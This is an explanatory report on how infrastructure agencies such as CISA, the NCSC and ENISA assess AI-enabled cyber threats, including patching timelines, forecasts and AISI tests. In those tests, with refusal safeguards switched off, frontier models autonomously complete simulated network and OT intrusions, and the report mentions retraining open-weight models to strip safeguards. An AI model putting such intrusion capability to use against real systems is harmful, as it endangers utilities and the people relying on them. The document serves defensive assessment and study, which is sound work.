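# How critical infrastructure agencies assess and prepare for advanced AI threats

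## What critical infrastructure is and who protects it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems and services whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, economy or public health. It includes power grids, water supplies, hospitals, payment systems, railways and telephone networks. Government agencies help protect these systems from storms, accidents, sabotage and hacking, and now also plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which can help attackers find weaknesses in software and help defenders find and repair them first. What an agency can do about either use depends heavily on who owns the equipment, who has authority over it, and how long its computers have been in service.

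### What counts as critical

The US legal definition of critical infrastructure dates from 2001, when Congress was writing counterterrorism law after the September 11 attacks. It covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Officials struggled to turn this definition into a list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and an inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. Congress ordered a tighter list in 2007. By May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. The agency in charge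 of it told auditors that the results were still of little use.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. Soon after its founding in 2018, it listed 55 "national critical functions", such as generating electricity, that have to continue even if a particular building or machine fails. A list of functions suits software risks better than a list of sites. The same model of pump controller may be used in thousands of small waterworks, none of which would be listed among the country's most important assets, and a single flaw in that model exposes all of them at once.

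A single minor site can also matter a great deal. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas network from collapsing, and carmakers halted production.

### Why agencies mostly advise

The private sector owns and operates most US critical infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Towns and local districts own many waterworks. Since 1998, federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. These operators have the final responsibility for judging and reducing the risk to their own equipment. Federal agencies pass on warnings, scan for weaknesses, run exercises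 and publish advice.

CISA's powers over private companies are narrow. It can order federal agencies to fix a flaw in their systems, but it cannot give a power company the same order. When it finds a vulnerable device on the internet and cannot tell whose it is, a 2021 law lets it demand the customer's name from the internet provider so that it can warn the owner, who may ignore the warning. CISA's security standards for chemical plants were binding on private firms, but Congress let them lapse in July 2023. Other officials and regulators have stronger powers. The Secretary of Energy can give orders to grid operators during a declared emergency, and financial, nuclear and electricity regulators set rules for their own industries.

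This arrangement has practical advantages. Plant engineers know things that an official in Washington does not, such as which pump can safely stop, and companies talk more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. But an operator pays for better security itself, while its customers and neighbours bear much of the loss when something fails, so a firm that considers only its own finances will tend to spend too little. The record so far is inconclusive. Some of the partnerships drew little interest, according to the Congressional Research Service, and others seem to have helped lively professional communities to grow.

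Voluntary cooperation also depends on private discussion. From 2006, a legal framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies and officials discuss weaknesses without the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory bodies. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, ended the framework in March 2025. In early 2026 the press reported that the department was finalising a replacement. An executive order of March 2025 also called on state and local governments to take on more preparedness work, which points towards a less centralised system.

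### Who does what

The US divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal body that leads efforts to protect it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these agencies as the "day-to-day federal interface" for their sectors. Nine departments and agencies share the role. Their duties include assessing sector risks, such as those from AI.

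| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
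| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

CISA therefore coordinates all 16 sectors and is itself the lead agency for eight of them, plus the elections subsector, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The list of sectors has hardly changed in over a decade. In 2022 CISA recommended considering space and the bioeconomy as new sectors, but President Biden's memorandum of April 2024 kept the number at 16, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA published a four-year strategy in October 2026 while still recovering from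 major workforce cuts.

Britain separates advice from enforcement more sharply. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats, publishes technical guidance and helps with serious incidents. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises on physical security and insider threats. Neither is a regulator, and the power to compel operators lies with government departments and sector bodies such as Ofgem for energy, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, Ofcom for communications and the Bank of England for parts of finance.

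In the European Union, the central law is NIS2, a directive that sets cybersecurity and reporting duties for organisations in 18 sectors. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 11 of these as highly critical: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, IT service management, public administration and space. The other seven are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. Each member state writes NIS2 into its own law and appoints the authorities that supervise operators, such as the Federal Office for Information Security in Germany. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports them with guidance and shared analysis. Under the Commission's plan, ENISA also helps build a secure platform for testing AI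 in cyber defence.

The US lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors and the EU lists 18, partly because the EU counts drinking water and wastewater separately. The US uses its sectors mainly to organise voluntary partnerships, while the EU uses its list to help decide which organisations have legal duties.

The remaining countries follow one pattern or the other, with variations. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate gives technical advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre, while the Department of Home Affairs administers the critical infrastructure law. Canada's lead adviser is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. New Zealand has its own National Cyber Security Centre, inside the Government Communications Security Bureau. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, set up in 2025, coordinates the ministries that oversee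 each sector. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore both advises and regulates, and can set binding codes for the owners of critical computer systems.

### Office computers and plant controllers

Much of what these agencies publish depends on a distinction between two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles information such as email, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A failure in office IT may lose a company's data or expose its secrets, but a failure in OT can overflow a tank or wreck a turbine, so plant engineers put safety and continuous operation ahead of confidentiality.

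A typical controller in a water treatment plant is a small, rugged computer in a metal cabinet. Many times a second, it reads sensors for tank level, flow and chlorine concentration, runs a fixed program, and adjusts the pumps and valves. While it restarts, nothing regulates the process automatically. Pumps may stop, the chlorine dose may drift, and pressure in the pipes may fall far enough for dirty groundwater to seep in through leaks. Engineers therefore wait to restart it until a planned maintenance window, when staff are ready to run the equipment by hand. These windows can be months apart.

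The same controller may run for decades because it is part of a long-lived plant, whereas an office laptop lasts perhaps five years. Replacing a controller means rewiring the cabinet, then rewriting and retesting the program, and the new machine does the same job as the old one. A small utility with a tight budget therefore has little reason to scrap a working controller after twenty years. By then it is often a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software that is hard to update or that its maker no longer supports. Many such devices date from a time when outsiders could not reach the plant's network, and they carry out any command that arrives in the right format. Modbus, a control protocol from 1979 that is still common, has no password check in its basic form.

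Operators have since linked many plant networks to office networks so that engineers can work remotely and managers can watch production. A problem in one network can now shut down the other. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which runs what GAO describes as the largest fuel pipeline in the US. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, although there was no sign that the intruders had reached the pipeline's controls.

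### The life of a software flaw

A software flaw is one of the most useful ways for attackers to get into a system. A well-known flaw in Microsoft Windows shows the stages such a flaw goes through, and how much depends on the slowest stage.

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and it let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine. The US National Security Agency discovered it, built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and kept it secret for years. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing details. The flaw then gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list that CISA funds and that defenders everywhere use to make sure they are discussing the same problem. The catalogue nearly lost its funding in April 2025, but support from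 industry and government partners led to a renewed contract.

Microsoft released a patch, replacement code that removes the flaw, on 14 March 2017. A patch protects only the machines that receive it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In this case they did not need to, because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen EternalBlue tool on 14 April.

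Each organisation was then responsible for installing the patch. Someone had to learn of it, find every affected computer, check that the new code would not break other programs, and restart the machines. Many organisations had not finished by 12 May, 59 days after the patch became available, when the WannaCry worm began spreading through the same flaw. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Some organisations still had computers running Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft released a public patch for XP only after the attack had begun.

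The time to exploit is the time between a flaw becoming known and attackers using it. Sometimes it is zero or less, because attackers find the flaw before the maker does. An operator is safe from a flaw only if it installs the patch before attackers are ready to use the flaw. Office IT teams can often do that in days or weeks, but a water plant that restarts its controllers twice a year usually cannot, and a legacy controller may never get a patch. Engineers can then only make the device harder to attack, for instance by putting it behind a firewall, switching off functions it does not need and watching its traffic for odd commands.

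### The vocabulary of AI

Agencies worry about AI largely because it could speed up several of these stages. One term in their documents is "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 may therefore be ordinary by 2026. The European Commission includes models still under development as well as those already available.

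An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot can explain what a flaw is, an agent given a network address and a goal can run a scanner, read the results, write code, try it, and start again when it fails.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and a skilled user can retrain it to strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot watch what happens to those copies or recall them, whereas a company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers and cut them off. The Commission says that frontier abilities sit in a small number of models for now. It expects them to spread, to criminals among others, as what it calls open source models catch up. (Strictly,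 open source usually implies more than published weights, such as the code used in training.)

US federal documents written since late September 2026 may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their reports, websites and letters. This can mislead readers because in the technology industry superintelligence, normally one word, means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order's definition refers to the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set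 by people, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording, and federal law covers the same range of technology unless Congress amends it. But the order asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning could change. Usage is inconsistent in the meantime. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times. In a federal warning from this period, "SI" means AI of any strength, not only superhuman AI.

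## How agencies describe and forecast the AI threat

### The 2024 classification

In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published 28 pages of AI guidelines for critical infrastructure operators. The guidelines sort the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation.

An attack using AI might begin with a criminal having an AI agent find water utilities with a flawed remote-login program and write the code to break in. The utility doesn't have to own any AI. An attack on an AI system targets the operator's own model. For example, someone who tampers with the weather data that a grid company feeds into its demand-forecasting model can make it predict the wrong load. A design failure can occur without an attacker. If the company trained that model only on mild winters, the model may underestimate demand in a severe cold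 spell, leading the company to schedule too few power stations.

DHS recommended a four-part response: govern, map, measure and manage. The four parts come from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines*. For the forecasting model, "govern" would mean making someone answerable for its errors, "map" listing the decisions that depend on it, and "measure" testing it against past cold spells. To "manage" the risk, the company would rank the problems and act on the worst, perhaps by having a human forecaster check the figures in extreme weather.

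These steps suit a model that the operator owns. A water company cannot map or measure a criminal's AI, so it has to rely on ordinary security against attacks that use AI. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security firm AppOmni, told SC Media that operators would need more concrete help, such as configuration checklists and code samples.

DHS wrote the guidelines under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The main warnings to operators in 2026 do not use the three headings, but agencies still use the distinctions behind them. The NCSC, for example, still treats AI inside infrastructure as a target. According to *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026), the agency's 2026 annual review warns that such AI gives attackers more to aim at in hospitals, airports and power stations. Design failures belong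 more to engineering guidance and are mostly absent from the threat forecasts, because intelligence agencies assess adversaries and there may be none behind a badly trained model. Attacks using AI now get most of the attention and are the subject of nearly all the forecasts.

### What "highly likely" means

The NCSC makes its forecasts in a fixed vocabulary that British intelligence analysts share. Each term stands for a range of probabilities:

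| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Some of these terms indicate higher probabilities than they suggest in ordinary speech. An "unlikely" event has roughly a one in four to one in three chance, which is far too high for a power company to ignore. A "realistic possibility" has a nearly even chance. The terms also don't indicate how much harm an event would cause, so an "almost certain" rise in attacks could be small.

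### The British forecasts

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It warned in particular about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. By December 2024 it had reported that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks.

The NCSC made its forecast with at least 95% confidence, but its incident counts neither confirm nor refute it, because they do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. In the year to August 2024 the NCSC handled 89 incidents that it rated "nationally significant". The next year it handled 204, out of 429 incidents in all, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Incidents in the more serious "highly significant" group rose by 50%, which Jarnecki (2025), a researcher at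 the London defence think tank RUSI, took as a sign that the threat was growing faster than defences. But in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and rated only 80 as nationally significant, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. Attacks may have become less serious, or reporting and grading may have changed.

The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 and was much more specific. The NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that helps people find software flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It thought AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting publicly known flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It thought this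 was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, especially to poorly secured OT.

The same assessment includes two less confident judgements that are important to operators. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks, from first scan to final damage, were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part. It also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve or improved too slowly. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by then, so it considered a divide almost certain between organisations that kept up and a large group that did not.

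The forecast about finding flaws has held up well. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Officials cite these numbers as evidence that AI is changing security, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But patched flaws are a success for defenders, and at the start of November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Later that month, the NCSC did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

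The British analysts were less successful in predicting where the strongest tools would come from, though they did warn that "technical surprise is likely". In 2025 they expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Less than a year later a private company, Anthropic, announced Mythos Preview. According to New Zealand's NCSC in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), Anthropic said the model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits by itself. The announcement does not strictly contradict the forecast, because Anthropic is not an attacker. But the analysts had assumed that advanced capability would require a state's money and expertise, and a general-purpose product could put it within reach of many more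 people.

Their judgement on fully automated attacks now looks doubtful too, although it did give such attacks a 25–35% chance. In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a new assessment with projections to 2028. A month later, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

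Between those two assessments, in a lecture on 17 June 2026, Horne forecast that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) also gives his figures for the year to May. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed that about 75% had links to states.

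The flaws in a legacy controller may have been public for years, so an attacker does not need AI to discover them. The slow part is finding the devices and adapting the attack to each small site's unusual configuration. AI agents could do much of that work, which would remove some of the protection that small utilities get from being obscure and not worth a skilled person's time.

It is too early to judge this forecast, but an incident in October 2026 showed how exposed such equipment is. Hackers raised the temperature in supermarket refrigeration systems in France, and the incident also affected other countries, including Britain. According to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), Horne said that this was not an AI attack and that the French systems were old, no longer received updates, and were connected directly to the internet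 with default passwords.

The most widely reported forecast was in the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026. The agency judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028. It also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then, and named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

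The June and November forecasts are about different events, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" does not show that the risk rose. In June the NCSC predicted exploitation "at scale" across infrastructure, whereas a single ransomware attack on one operator could fulfil the November prediction. Such an attack is much easier to bring about, so it should have the higher probability even if nothing changed between the two forecasts. An attack on infrastructure can also count without cutting off anyone's power or water.

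Public accounts of the forecast also left out some of its uncertainty. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" and gives no probability. The Straits Times ran a similar headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Yet "highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens. The deadline is also imprecise, since "by 2028" could mean the start of that year, 14 months after the review, or the end of it, 26 months after. It may be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that consults a model while it runs, which investigators may be able to detect, or one that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, which may look like any other malware.

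The forecasts agree on how AI will change attacks. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Its 2026 review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, similarly forecasts that hostile actors will probably keep the same goals but pursue them with more speed, scale and efficiency. Horne expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find in large numbers.

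### Months or years

Five days after Horne's June lecture, he and the heads of five other agencies signed a shorter and more urgent warning. They lead the cybersecurity work of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The American signatories came from CISA and the National Security Agency. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) said that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

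They addressed company boards and executives rather than technicians. They asked these leaders to find out how exposed their organisation is and who is accountable, to put basic security first, to give their security chiefs authority and money, and to stay involved as the threat changes. They then listed five practical actions:

- Cut the number of systems that outsiders can reach, and isolate any that have no need of a connection.
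- Install patches faster, with attention to operational systems that have long update cycles.
- Deal with legacy systems, which the agencies call "strategic liabilities".
- Limit who can use critical systems, and check their identity properly.
- Rehearse for incidents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The six agency heads offered almost no evidence for their timeline. They cited no incident, test result or named model, and they did not use probability terms. They may have been relying on classified material, or on capabilities that developers had announced that spring, but a reader cannot tell. They also did not make clear what they expected to happen within months. They may have meant that models would become much better at finding flaws, which was reasonable and arguably already true. If they meant that attacks on operators would be transformed, the claim was bolder, and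 nobody can judge whether it came true without a threshold for how much attacks must change. Horne's two June messages are compatible if "months" refers to what the models can do and "by 2028" refers to attackers' large-scale use of them, but an operator who read only one message could easily get the wrong deadline.

New Zealand's NCSC had given more concrete advice two months earlier, on 23 April 2026, partly in response to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. It distinguished that model's reported abilities from those of other frontier models. The other models could also find flaws, it said, but turning a flaw into a working exploit was not yet automatic with them, and their safeguards could hinder it.

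The agency then gave senior leaders a list of questions for their security teams. The most useful question is how the organisation would manage if it had to install patches more often. A bank might answer with a staffing plan, while a waterworks that has to wait for planned shutdowns to patch its controllers would learn that they need some other protection. The agency's advice for technical staff includes removing unused programs, dividing networks into separate zones, and using AI to check code before release.

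How long the strongest capabilities stay with a few companies depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC thought that capable open-source models probably made it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence, but it did not say when they would match the frontier. ENISA estimated that open-weight models would match frontier capability in 9 to 12 months. If that period is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027.

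This estimate is more useful for planning than "months, not years" because an operator can compare it with a maintenance schedule. A plant with two shutdowns a year would get one or two chances to make changes before a model of that strength was freely available. The estimate is limited, though, because models can match each other on general benchmarks and still differ at writing exploits, and attackers need time to build working tools around a new model. The best models also improve in the meantime, so defenders with access to the newest ones could still be ahead.

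### Whether the basics are enough

Despite talk of transformation, the agencies' advice has barely changed. New Zealand's NCSC calls effective security controls the best line of defence, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledge that their five actions "are not new". There are good reasons for this continuity, although it can look like complacency.

Most successful attacks still use familiar routes. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the 2026 review began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Martin reports that state-linked hackers often used the same routes, and exploited flaws that already had a patch.

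If AI mainly scales up these methods, the old controls should keep much of their value, because they block a route no matter who or what is using it. A second login check can stop an attacker with a stolen password whether a person or a model wrote the phishing message. An AI agent cannot reach a pump controller over the internet if the controller has no internet connection. Some controls also help against flaws nobody has found yet. For example, a barrier between the office and plant networks can contain an intruder however they got into the office network.

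The NCSC also thinks that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can put sensors on them, alter them and decide what counts as normal. But it calls this advantage "not a given". The advantage is also weaker in infrastructure than in an office, because a small utility often cannot alter its controllers at short notice and may have nobody to watch the sensors.

The Five Eyes agency heads say that breaches will occur and that unknown flaws will keep emerging, which is why they ask for rehearsed recovery plans. The agencies do not promise that basic security measures will keep every attacker out. They seem to be claiming that these measures are still the best use of the next pound or dollar, which is probably right for most operators on the evidence so far.

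Nobody has told operators how they would know if the advice to focus on basics stopped being right. The 88% figure covers a year that ended in August 2026. Attackers take easy routes because those routes are open, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would do to a company that had closed them. What counts as "basics" can also change while the wording of the advice stays the same. Patching within a month may be prompt enough when attackers need two months to write an exploit, but not when they need two days. The reasoning also risks being circular, because after almost any breach an investigator can find some basic measure that the victim neglected and conclude that the advice was right.

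The Five Eyes heads expect the threat to change within months and want operators to deal with legacy systems, but replacing a plant's controllers can take years. Until then, operators have to rely mainly on isolating the old systems, which may cut off the remote access their engineers depend on.

The six agency heads warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, but they don't say which observations should make an operator revise them. Two measures would help. An operator can compare the current time to exploit with its own slowest patching time, and treat any system that takes longer to patch as permanently exposed. The second measure has to come from the agencies, since they see incidents across many organisations. They could publish the share of serious breaches in which the victim already had the recommended controls in place and working. A small, steady share would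 mean the advice is still working, but operators would need to know quickly if it started to rise.

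## What tests of frontier models show about attack capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before and after release and works with the NCSC. In these tests, the institute knows exactly which model attacked which system, how many times it tried and how far it got. Incident reports rarely contain all of this, because victims often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI. But the test targets are artificial and in some important ways easier to attack than a real company's network.

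### How the tests work

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

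Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

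A model may solve a range on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI typically makes ten attempts. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Using the same limit for every model makes their results comparable. But Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens could expect better results.

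AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. The average is useful for tracking models that never finish. The number of finished attempts is a better measure of what a model can do unaided, because a model that stops halfway has not taken over the network. A skilled person might be able to continue from there, however.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

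Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, did so in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

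A model that finishes three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better at this range. But an attacker who can retry easily does not need a high success rate. At three in ten, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network the attempts might not be independent, because a failed one could alert the defenders.

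Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology (OT), is the most directly relevant to infrastructure. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary IT, so AISI warned that its failure to complete the range did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking OT. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

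These few successes were on one simulated site, and a real plant has protections that a simulation may lack. Still, operators can no longer assume that a model working alone cannot complete an attack on industrial systems. In the earlier failure, the model struggled with the office-style computers, so models' progress at attacking company networks also matters for power stations and waterworks.

### Zero Energy

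AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted by its designers for models to find, and its security controls are stronger, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Two OpenAI models solved the test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

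Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and $429 of model use, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168. The "five hours" in the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
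| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The people who built Zero Energy spent five months on it and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also saw the models work in a new way, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. The institute calls this "original and experimental security research".

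Two features of the test limit what its result shows. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or restrict help with hacking. It also made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

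OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. One way to qualify for this rating is for a model to be able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating.

Another evaluator, Irregular, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators could both be right, because they used different targets, "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and AISI's error gave the models an advantage.

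### How long a task can models complete?

A range can show that one model is better than another, but once models solve it every time, it cannot show how fast they are improving. To measure improvement, AISI uses time horizons, which express a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. The model itself may take much more or less time.

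AISI calculates a model's time horizon from a set of self-contained hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes by this method.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The usual formula for projecting such a trend is

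H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the starting time horizon, t is the number of months that have passed and d is the doubling time.

Someone using this formula in early 2026 would have predicted that models would reliably complete a full day's expert work in September 2027. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, five doublings give 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours, and at 4.7 months each they take 23.5 months. With the older doubling time of eight months, they take 40 months, which moves the date to January 2029.

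Both dates were far too late. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the token budget. AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but that it could not yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Some of the error comes from the method. AISI fits its curve to the most capable models of each period, and a projection from a single model's score can start above or below that curve. Six long tasks are also a small sample, and they might be unusually easy for a model. AISI has human timings for only some of them. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI cannot use the set to measure how far beyond that the newest models can go.

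A projection from today could be too high or too low. Progress could slow if developers run short of computing power or useful training material, or speed up as AI does more of the research. The measurements also depend on the token budget. Without a token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates from the results of METR, a non-profit evaluator, that time horizons in software engineering have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that time horizons for hacking tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's trend is an accident of the tasks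 it chose. But all three estimates measure difficulty by human working time, so any flaw in that measure would affect them all.

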